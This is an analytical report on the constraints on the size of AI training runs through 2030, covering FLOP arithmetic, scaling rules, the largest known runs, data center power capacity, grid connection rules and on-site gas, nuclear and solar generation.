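# What Will Limit the Size of AI Training Runs Through 2030

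## How a training run is measured and what it means for a limit to bind

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model. Thousands of computer chips work for weeks or months, adjusting the billions or trillions of numbers that make up the model until it predicts text and performs tasks well. The term excludes earlier experiments and the later work of serving users. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each a single addition or multiplication. These totals are so large that they are written in scientific notation, where 2e25 means 2 followed by 25 zeros.

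Developers have made their largest runs four to five times bigger each year. In 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI computing, compared this pace with some of the fastest technological expansions on record. Mobile phone adoption doubled each year at its peak, and solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year between 2001 and 2010. Growth this fast needs more and more electricity, chips, text and money, and eventually one of them will run short. We need a common unit to work out which one, and at what size of run.

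### From chips to FLOP

Four quantities fix the size of a run:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds

The peak is the highest speed in the manufacturer's specification. No run reaches it, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the share of the peak that a run achieves.

Meta trained its openly released language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, and Epoch AI puts the total at 4e25 FLOP. An H100 peaks at about 1e15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, 16,000 of them would have performed about 1e26 FLOP in 72 days, so utilization was about 40%.

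The same arithmetic gives the size of run that a power supply can support. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI estimates that its share of networking, CPUs, cooling and power distribution raises the total to about 1,700 watts. One gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, therefore powers about 590,000 H100s. Running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second each, they would perform about 2e27 FLOP.

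That answer depends heavily on the chips and on how the developer uses them. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| One gigawatt at 40% utilization | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit numbers, 100 days | 2e27 |
| 8-bit numbers | 4e27 |
| Chips four times as energy-efficient | 1.6e28 |
| 300 days | 5e28 |

The second row reflects a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. These are less precise, but an H100 can process about twice as many of them per second, and Epoch AI expects the largest runs to use them by 2030. The third row extends the trend in chip efficiency. The peak speed per watt of training chips rose about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, and at that rate the chips of 2030 would be about four times as efficient as those of 2024. The run grows 24-fold from the first row to the last on the same electricity supply.

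A FLOP total also counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Two runs of 1e26 FLOP can therefore differ by a factor of two in chip time, and published figures often omit the numerical precision used.

Large sites use many kinds of chip, from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. To compare sites, analysts count in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's method note for *Largest AI Data Center* bases the conversion on peak speed at 8 bits, which overstates how fast some newer chips are at 16 bits. Nvidia's Rubin chip is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while the usual ratio is two, according to Vladimir Nesov in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. At that ratio, a site of Rubin chips rated at 1 million H100e would match only about 450,000 H100s at 16 bits.

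### Tokens, parameters and updates

The identity above gives the work that the hardware can do. A second formula gives the work that a model needs.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are its adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. Software measures how wrong the predictions were, works backward through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and then shifts all the parameters slightly, which counts as one update.

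The chips process a batch of tokens in parallel, often millions of them, and make one update for the whole batch, because updating after every token would be too slow. A larger batch can be split among more chips, but the updates must happen in sequence because each starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Larger batches reduce the number of updates a run needs, but increases beyond the critical batch size help little.

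The standard estimate of pretraining compute is C = 6ND, where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP, close to the 4e25 above.

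The rule is an approximation that leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, whose share of the computation grows with the length of the text. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters.

A developer with a fixed budget of FLOP still has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to study that choice, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same amount of computation.

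With 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 120N². The one-gigawatt run of 2e27 FLOP would then suit a model of about 4 trillion parameters trained on 82 trillion tokens. Compute grows with the square of N, so a run 100 times larger needs only ten times as much text. With batches of 16 million tokens, the one-gigawatt run would take about 5 million updates, and finishing in 100 days would require one every 1.7 seconds.

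The Chinchilla ratio is best treated as a convention for converting data into FLOP. Developers often depart from it because a smaller model trained on more data costs less to serve. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on nearly 40 tokens per parameter, and Nesov uses 60 to 120 for mixture-of-experts models. At 40 tokens per parameter, the 2e27 FLOP run would need about 115 trillion tokens.

Pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how the attempts score. The operations used for RL count toward a run's total, but the Chinchilla ratio doesn't apply to them. Where one run ends depends partly on counting conventions. For example, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3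 further.

### The largest runs so far

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP to train. xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model above 1e26 in Epoch AI's data. Its successor, Grok 4, took about 5e26, and Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in mid-2026. A later model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, appears to have passed it. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times figure of nearly 1e27 calculations for Astra.

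Estimates of the growth rate have risen from about 4x a year in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis to 4.6x in its 2025 projections, and then to roughly 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. GPT-6 Astra falls below that trend. It is about 50 times the size of GPT-4 and came about three and a half years later, which is closer to 3x a year. Growth of 4x to 5x a year would have produced a run of 3e27 to 6e27 FLOP by now. One model is weak evidence of a slowdown, especially since both of its figures are uncertain, but it is a reason not to assume that the historical rate still holds.

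Estimates of training compute are uncertain because the leading developers have stopped publishing the figures for their models. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) describes these figures as often proprietary, so outsiders have to infer them. For example, to find models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for models whose benchmark scores matched those of models already known to exceed that level, then estimated the training compute of the models it found.

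A rare disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 suggests how far off such inferences can be. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes RL, as backslashN pointed out. Nesov had put the Claude Opus 4 series at about 3e26 (in 8-bit operations) and, after the disclosure, halved the estimate of the chip time behind it. The disclosure does not rule out bigger runs, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 1e26. It seems sensible to allow for an error of about threefold in any recent figure that a developer has not confirmed.

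A cap on FLOP limits the size of a run, which is only one of the factors that determine how good the model is. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

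Data centers are easier to observe than training runs because much about them can be learned from satellite images and permits. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or slightly more than tripled each year. Colossus 1 in Tennessee held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e, and Meta's Prometheus held it in late May 2026 with 760,000. Epoch AI projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July 2026, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) named Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data center in November. Under the plans Epoch AI tracks, Meta's Hyperion would hold the record in January 2028 with 3.7 million.

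At 40% utilization, 1.1 million H100e could perform nearly 4e27 FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit precision, and twice that at 8-bit. This is four to eight times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. There was already a surplus in December 2025. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could have done about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Those runs would total about 1.4e27 FLOP.

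### What makes a limit bind

A developer's power supply, chips, money, data and speed of updates each limit the size of a training run, and each limit can be expressed in FLOP. The lowest limit determines the largest feasible run. The input that sets this limit is the binding constraint, and adding more of any other input would not allow a larger run.

Epoch AI's 2024 projections for 2030 illustrate what it means for a limit to bind. A 5-gigawatt campus would support a run of about 2e29 FLOP, and the chips available to one developer for training would support about 9e29. Communication delays would not limit a run until at least 3e30 FLOP. On these figures power binds, and doubling the supply of chips would not allow a larger run. But the estimate for chips ranges from 1e29 to 5e30 and the one for data from 6e28 to 2e32, so either limit could turn out to be lower than the one for power. Epoch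 AI considers power likely, but not certain, to bind first.

The ceilings also depend on one another. A five-gigawatt campus can support 2e29 FLOP only if the run lasts more than 300 days and uses the more efficient chips of 2030. The same campus could perform about a third as much computation in 100 days. The power ceiling therefore depends on assumptions about run length and chip design, so forecasters can agree on how much power will be available and still disagree on how large a run it allows.

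A run can also be smaller than the limits allow because its developer wants the chips for other work or prefers to wait. Nesov mentions a pretraining run that Anthropic has voluntarily put off until January 2027. Today's largest run is therefore weak evidence of how large a run is feasible.

Ceilings also differ in what it would take to raise them. The limit on the speed of updates is physical, since signals take time to travel between chips, and on given hardware no amount of money can make sequential steps happen at once. Power is mostly a matter of cost, because a developer who cannot get enough from the grid can pay for new generation. Epoch AI expected the infrastructure to power a run's chips to cost about 40% as much as the chips themselves by 2030. This added cost does not reduce the size of the run unless the developer runs out of money, in which case money is the binding constraint.

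Delay is harder to classify because whether it limits a run depends on when the run takes place. Epoch AI estimated that a large expansion of gas or solar power would take three to five years from the decision to build. If a developer decided to build at the end of 2026, the new power would arrive between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. That would be too late for a run in 2028, whatever the budget, and might be too late for one in 2030.

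## Power for a single training site

A 5-GW training run would use less than half a percent of the United States' roughly 1,200 GW of generating capacity. But a run on one campus can use only the electricity that the power lines and substations serving that campus can deliver, and utilities have rarely had to deliver so much to one customer. Aluminum smelters, among the most energy-intensive industrial plants, draw up to about 1 GW. In 2024 the head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said that sites for a 1-GW data center existed but that finding one for 5 GW would be challenging.

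A developer can get around the local power limit by drawing on several regions, but must then move data between them. For a run that stays on one local grid, Epoch AI used Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center hub, as a benchmark. Nearly 300 data centers there had a combined peak capacity of 5 GW in 2024, and the utilities' growth plans implied about 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI thought a local run above 10 GW was unlikely because it would need more power than the whole hub. The benchmark comes from one region's plans and is not a physical limit, but nothing built since contradicts it.

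### The 6 GW estimate

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power needed in 2030 started from the 27 MW that Meta's cluster required for Llama 3.1 405B. If the largest run kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach 2e29 FLOP in 2030, or 5,000 times Llama's size. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the same energy over more days:

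27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.7 GW

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 GW. The estimate assumes a run three times as long as Llama's 72 days, or about 216 days. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the estimate depends on each.

| Assumption changed | Power for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 6 GW |
| Run lasts 100 days | 12 GW |
| Run lasts 300 days | 4 GW |
| Chip efficiency grows 40% a year from 2024 | 3 GW |
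| 8-bit numbers give a gain of 1.5x, not 2x | 8 GW |

Chips have become more energy-efficient about as fast as Epoch AI assumed. In September 2024 Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s and 139 MW of IT power capacity, which covers chips, servers and networking but not cooling. That is about 1,390 watts per H100. By late November 2026, according to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW for 1.475 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 845 watts each. Computing power per watt therefore rose roughly 25% a year, close to the assumed 28%. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, still needs nearly 1,270 watts per H100e, so the figure depends on whose chips a developer uses.

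Other evidence suggests faster gains in efficiency. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten months, which implies that computing per watt rose about 40% a year. This comparison is loose because different sites often held the two records. A fourfold gain by 2030 looks like a safe estimate and may be too low.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database says that, to the best of Epoch's knowledge, most frontier training runs have already switched to 8-bit numbers. That supports the 2024 estimate, but projections from today's runs cannot count the gain from the switch again. Developers also may not get the full doubling, since lower precision can hurt training or leave chips less fully used.

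Duration is harder to check because developers rarely disclose when a run starts. Grok 3's training may have taken about 120 days, only slightly longer than GPT-4's. If the largest runs stay near 100 days, a run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 12 GW, which is above the Northern Virginia benchmark.

The 5,000-fold increase is in doubt. GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 1e27 FLOP, used about 25 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, so compute would have to grow another 200-fold by 2030. If the largest run grows only threefold a year from here, it will reach roughly 1e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 and need about 3 GW. The 6 GW figure is best read as the power required to stay on the old trend.

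### The EPRI projection

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organization for the power industry, worked with Epoch AI on a newer projection. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) puts the largest run at 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. It uses growth rates where the 2024 estimate used totals:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

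EPRI assumed that compute would grow 4.2x a year, with a range of 3.6x to 4.9x, that efficiency would improve by 33% to 52% a year, and that training runs would lengthen by 10% to 20% a year. The lower efficiency figure is the average of two historical trends, 26% for a broad set of chips and 40% for nine widely used ones. The higher figure adds a switch to 8-bit numbers over five years. By drawing repeatedly from these ranges, EPRI estimated that power would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year, with a central estimate of 2.6x, from a base of about 100 MW in early 2025.

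Power for the largest runs had previously grown about 2.2x a year. EPRI's central estimate is higher, mainly because EPRI expects run lengths to grow more slowly than before. Frontier run lengths had been growing about 50% a year, which cannot continue for long when competitors release new models every few months. If they grow 15% a year, runs would last about 200 days in 2030, close to the 216 days in the 2024 estimate.

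The projection's weak point is its assumption that compute would keep growing even if developers could not extend their training runs. A developer in that position might build a larger cluster to compensate, or might accept a smaller run. EPRI acknowledges this, and it did not model whether anyone could supply the power. Epoch AI also cautions that the upper end may not be feasible by 2030. The range of 4 to 16 GW is therefore an estimate of how much power developers would want if scaling continued, and gives little indication of how much they can get.

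### What developers have built

The 6 GW estimate and the EPRI projection refer to total facility power at peak, while Epoch AI's rankings of real campuses use IT power, which excludes cooling and power conversion. Cooling and power conversion add 20% to 40% to IT power, so a total of 6 GW corresponds to 4.3 to 5 GW of IT power. Servers and networking also roughly double the power that the chips need, so only about 40% of the total capacity of an H100 campus goes to the chips.

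Comparing a campus's IT power with its planned total power can make a finished campus look unfinished. EPRI listed OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, as a 1.2-GW project due in 2026. Epoch AI now puts it at 824 MW of IT power, or about 1.15 GW in total if overheads add 40%. If so, the developers have delivered nearly all of the planned power on time.

The table combines Epoch AI's late-November figures for operating sites with the completion plans in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 and New Carlisle appear twice because they are still expanding.

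| Campus | Owner | IT power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2.26 GW | Planned for 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1.93 GW | Planned for 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 1.75 GW | Planned for 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1.63 GW | Planned for 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1.53 GW | Planned for 2027 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1.25 GW | Operating |
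| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1.04 GW | Operating |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 0.82 GW | Operating |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 0.68 GW | Operating |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 0.64 GW | Operating |

Epoch AI infers many of these figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and expects 80% of the estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Average power consumption is usually 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

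Announcements are a much less reliable guide. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW and that half of those will reach their planned capacity, so only 25% of the planned power will be used. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since a site that falls short of its plan still uses some power. The full discount also shouldn't apply to the sites in the table, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely.

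In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3x a year (90% interval 1.9x to 2.7x). The record rose from 237 MW at Google's Papillion campus in Nebraska in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. Planned expansions at New Carlisle and Colossus 2 would roughly keep pace with that trend into early 2027. But the three record-setting sites due in 2028 would have about half the power the trend predicts, and a line fitted to the later points grows only 1.5x a year.

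This might be the start of a real slowdown, but the evidence is thin. The trend rests on six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record, and the dates for future sites are uncertain. Construction may not have started yet on some of the sites that will set records in 2028, since the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI still believes it has found most of the sites that will set records through 2028.

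If power capacity grew 2.3x a year, the largest single site would have about 26 GW of IT power by mid-2030. That is several times the benchmark for an entire hub, so this rate almost certainly cannot last. If capacity instead grew 1.5x a year from Fairwater Wisconsin's planned 2.26 GW, the largest site would have about 5.4 GW in mid-2030, or 6.5 to 7.5 GW including cooling. That is enough for the 6 GW run and falls in the lower half of EPRI's range.

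With 2030 chips, 8-bit numbers, 40% utilization and a 200-day run, each gigawatt of facility power supports about 3.3e28 FLOP. A campus on the slower path would allow a run of a little over 2e29 FLOP, about the same as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, and a 10 GW campus would allow about 3e29. If no campus larger than Fairwater Wisconsin opens, the limit would be about 6e28 FLOP, which is what its 2.7 GW of total power would support with 2028 chips. These figures all assume that one run uses the whole campus.

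### Connecting to the grid

A developer who wants grid power applies to the local utility, and a large request usually also involves the operator of the regional transmission network. Engineers simulate the grid with the new load, both at peak demand and with a major line or power plant out of service. If the simulation shows overloaded equipment or unstable voltage, the utility has to plan upgrades, which for a gigawatt campus can mean new substations and high-voltage lines. The parties then settle who pays. The campus can draw its full load only when the upgrades are complete. Each large project changes the results for others nearby, so when one developer withdraws, engineers may have to repeat part of the work.

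The wait for a grid connection can outlast construction of the data center. Colossus 1 began operating in mid-2024 with a grid connection of only 8 MW and about a dozen gas turbines on site, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. A year later, EPRI reported that the site's 300 MW grid supply was expected by the fall of 2025.

Waits depend on the region because there is no single national queue. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, and its territory includes Northern Virginia. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) covers much of the central plains. Texas has more of the sites in Epoch AI's database than any other state, and its grid is mostly outside federal jurisdiction.

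Elsewhere, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission, and it spent much of 2026 pressing grid operators to change their rules. In orders issued in June, it found that the major operators' rules for connecting large loads appeared inadequate for data centers (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC will impose its own solutions if the operators fail to fix the problems. The orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

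PJM had its own plan, under which it could curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC rejected most of it on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

The major grid operators filed new proposals with FERC on November 16. PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together in one one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators concentrated on flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their own generation, and making costs clearer. A one-year study would make the process more predictable, but it would not make transmission lines faster to build.

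States regulate the rates and terms on which utilities sell power to customers, and more of them are adopting special tariffs for large loads, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. These tariffs commonly require long contracts or minimum payments so that other customers do not pay for lines built for a data center that never opens. They also make speculative requests more expensive, which should help developers who intend to build.

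### Cutting demand at peak hours

Utilities size the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so it has spare capacity most of the time. A campus that agrees to cut its demand during those hours could connect before all the upgrades are finished. *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* (Savalia, 2026), an opinion piece by an electrical engineer, argues that customers ready to do this will get power soonest. FERC has already approved a service of this kind at SPP, which offers large loads transmission without guaranteeing that it will always be available. The rejection of PJM's plan does not rule out such voluntary arrangements, because that plan would have imposed curtailment on customers who did not bring new generation.

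If the agreement allows 100 hours of power cuts a year and all of them fall within a 200-day training run, the run would lose only about 2% of its time. A developer who accepted the cuts in order to connect a year earlier would gain more than 8,600 hours of operation in that first year.

A training run can also stop and later resume from a saved copy of the model, which training software makes regularly because hardware failures interrupt large runs anyway. Reducing power partially is harder because the chips work in step, so switching off some of them stalls the rest until the software redistributes the work. Slowing all the chips together avoids this. A campus that also serves users has less freedom to reduce power, unless it can send their requests elsewhere.

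How much warning a site gets before its power is cut probably matters more than the total number of hours it is cut. With an hour's warning, a developer can save the model and reduce power gradually. An emergency cut within seconds could lose the work done since the last save, and a sudden swing of a gigawatt can disturb the grid. Batteries or generators could replace the lost power, but Epoch AI notes that backup capacity at the largest AI data centers is increasingly well below their peak demand. Many of them would therefore have to reduce computing.

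## Power plants built for AI campuses

A developer who cannot wait for the grid can build a power plant next to the data center. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Some of these plants run the campus until it gets a grid connection and then become its backup. Others will be the campus's only source of power for years.

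AI labs including OpenAI and Anthropic have leased more than 10 GW of power from plants built for AI campuses, according to the market research firm Cleanview. Little of it is running yet. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) forecasts that such plants will power about 3 GW of US computing capacity by the end of 2026. The three write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on AI infrastructure.

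### The types of generator

Most of these plants burn natural gas. The most efficient are combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust from a large gas turbine to boil water and drive a second turbine. They are also the slowest to build, taking four to six years from planning to operation in some regions, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). Developers have therefore turned to smaller machines: industrial turbines, jet engines adapted for use on the ground, and reciprocating engines, which work like a car's but can be 45 feet long. Fuel cells also run on natural gas, but they produce electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning the gas.

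The table gives the cost of building each type. The figures for small turbines, engines and fuel cells come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), and prices have been rising since. The combined-cycle figure comes from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis.

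| Generator | Cost per kW | Time to first power | AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle turbines | $1,500 | 4–6 years | xAI: 1.9 GW, ordered in 2025 |
| Small and aircraft-derived turbines | $1,500–2,000 | 1–3 years, or months if rented | Google, Texas: 930 MW, announced by 2026 |
| Reciprocating engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | OpenAI, Texas: 2.3 GW, close to starting in September 2026 |
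| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks after delivery | Google, Wyoming: 900 MW, announced by 2026 |
| Existing nuclear | Nothing to build | Depends on grid approval | Amazon, Pennsylvania: 1.92 GW, agreed in 2025 |
| Restarted nuclear | About $1,900 | About 4 years | Microsoft, Pennsylvania: 835 MW, agreed in 2024 |
| Small modular reactors | Perhaps $20,000 | 2030 or later | Google and Kairos Power: 500 MW by 2035, agreed in 2024 |
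| Solar with batteries | About $8,000 | Under 2 years | Crusoe, Nevada: 12 MW, running since June 2025 |

The nuclear options add little power before 2030. Amazon's campus sits beside a 2.5 GW plant, and its original contract was for up to 960 MW delivered directly. Two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs, and federal regulators blocked an expansion of the direct supply. The plant's owner later agreed to sell Amazon a larger amount through the grid. Such deals give a campus a large, steady supply but take it from existing customers. Microsoft's deal adds supply by reviving a closed reactor at Three Mile Island for about $1.6 billion. When the companies announced the deal, they expected the reactor to restart in 2028. Few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to revive. Cost estimates for small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build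 largely in factories, are mostly guesswork. The table uses the last estimate for a NuScale project in Idaho before its backers canceled it in 2023, which was $9.3 billion for 462 MW.

Solar power needs a lot of land but no fuel or pipeline. If panels average a quarter of their peak output, supplying a steady gigawatt takes at least 4 GW of panels, which would cover about 24,000 acres at 6 acres per megawatt. It also takes about 16 GWh of batteries for the hours without sun. At an assumed $1,000 per kilowatt for panels and $250 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the two would cost $8 billion, not counting any extra capacity for winter or long cloudy spells. Crusoe's site in Nevada had power 99.2% of the time over seven months, but it has the grid as backup and its panels probably average only about 3 MW.

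The US grid is available about 99.93% of the time, and a plant that serves a single campus needs spare machines to come close to that. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a 200 MW campus with nine 30 MW turbines. Seven run, an eighth starts if one fails, and the ninth allows for maintenance. Small units make spares cheap but require more maintenance overall. A 2 GW plant of 5 MW engines might need more than 2,000 minor services a year. The cells in fuel cell systems wear out after five or six years.

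Small turbines, engines and fuel cells can deliver new gigawatts to AI campuses before 2030. Large turbines can too, but only for developers who have already reserved them, because the first open delivery slots are after 2030. Solar could also meet that date in principle, since Epoch AI estimated that it takes less than two years to build, but nobody has yet run a campus of even 100 MW mainly on panels and batteries.

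### The cost of power next to the cost of chips

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the cost of using a gas plant with carbon capture to power an H100, a chip that cost $30,000 and needed 1.7 kW. Building the plant would add up to $4,000 per chip and running it would add about $2,000, or 20% of the chip's price in total. Epoch AI expected chip speed per dollar to rise eightfold by 2030 and speed per watt to rise fourfold. Each dollar of chips would then need twice as much power, raising the added cost to 40% of the chip's price.

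Holbrook and colleagues put the current price of a power plant for an off-grid campus at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, including spare machines. With cooling, such a campus draws around 1.3 GW. Running it at full power for five years at Epoch AI's operating cost of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $2.6 billion. As for the chips, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity cost $50 billion to $60 billion, of which Nvidia's products were about $35 billion. The new ratio is then:

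($5 billion + $2.6 billion) / $35 billion ≈ 22%

The share is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, although these plants do not capture carbon. The predicted rise to 40% depended on chips becoming cheaper per watt, which has not happened so far. Epoch AI's figures imply about $17,000 of chips per kilowatt in 2024, and Huang's imply about $35,000, though his also include networking equipment.

The price of delay matters more than either percentage. A gigawatt of AI computing rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so the whole power plant costs about as much as five or six months' rent. If a developer buys fuel cells at $4,000 per kilowatt instead of engines at $2,000, and installs 1.6 kW of generators per kilowatt of computing, as OpenAI's Texas campus will, the extra cost is about $3.3 billion per gigawatt of computing. The fuel cells are worth the extra cost if they let the campus open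 more than four months sooner. A developer who uses the campus for training collects no rent, but a delay still deprives it of computing worth the same amount.

Holbrook and colleagues go much further, saying that a gigawatt serving a leading model can earn $100 billion a year, enough to repay the cost of the plant in under three weeks. That figure seems to apply to the most profitable use during a severe shortage of computing, but the case for paying for expensive power doesn't depend on it.

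### Patel's case that power will keep scaling

Dylan Patel uses this cost comparison to argue that power will not stop AI from scaling in the United States. He calculates that an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that doubling the price of electricity would raise this to only about $1.50. Buyers can therefore accept inefficient generators at more than twice the price of a combined-cycle plant. Three companies dominate the market for the largest turbines, but Patel's firm was tracking more than 16 suppliers of gas generators of all kinds. He expects several of these technologies to deliver tens of gigawatts each by 2030, and all of them together hundreds.

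Patel also says that batteries and rarely used gas plants could cover peak hours on the existing grid, which would free about 20% of its capacity, or 200 GW, for data centers. Patel concedes that the regulation would be difficult and that skilled labor is a huge constraint, but argues that supply chains for generators are far simpler than those for chips.

Orders since then mostly support the first part of the argument. By September 2026, SemiAnalysis had counted 75 GW of binding orders for generators to power AI computing on site, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter. The number of manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts had risen from 12 to 22 in a year. But in March Patel had spoken of hundreds of gigawatts of orders, which must have included many that were not binding. Most of the generators under binding orders have not been delivered, and some of those orders belong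 to speculators who have no site for them.

We think Patel is probably right about the national total. With the same margin of spare capacity as OpenAI's Texas campus, 75 GW of generators would power about 46 GW of computing, far more than any projected training run needs. But the size of a run at a single site depends on how many gigawatts of generators can get fuel and permits there.

### Fuel, permits and backup at one site

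In 2024, NextEra's chief executive named pipelines as a likely obstacle. One large pipeline can carry enough gas. A developer in Texas contracted for 150 million cubic feet a day to run about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, a 36-inch line under construction in Louisiana, with a capacity of a billion cubic feet a day, could supply 5 GW. The difficulty is getting permission to lay the pipe. The pipeline for Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico was due to open in August 2026, but regulators had not approved a route by then, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. A developer whose pipeline stays inside Texas deals mainly with one state agency, which helps explain why so many of these plants are going there.

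Air-quality rules are a harder problem for a very large campus. Under federal law, a plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year generally faces a full review, which includes computer modeling of its effect on the air and a public comment period. Regulators calculate emissions as if the plant ran at full power all year. At a fairly clean rate of 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a gas plant reaches 250 tons at only 259 MW, so a 5 GW plant would emit about 19 times the threshold. The threshold is lower where the air is already bad, and is 25 tons in Dallas and Houston. The law requires a decision within a year of a complete application, so the review mainly causes delay.

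The developer of Oracle's New Mexico project tried to avoid that review by dividing the plant in two and proposing a limit for each half just below 250 tons. State officials doubted that they could enforce limits so close to the threshold. After the proposed limits were lowered and the public submitted more than 7,000 comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells that would emit about 37 tons. Even so, the state's supreme court paused the new permit process in August and refused on September 1 to let the process resume.

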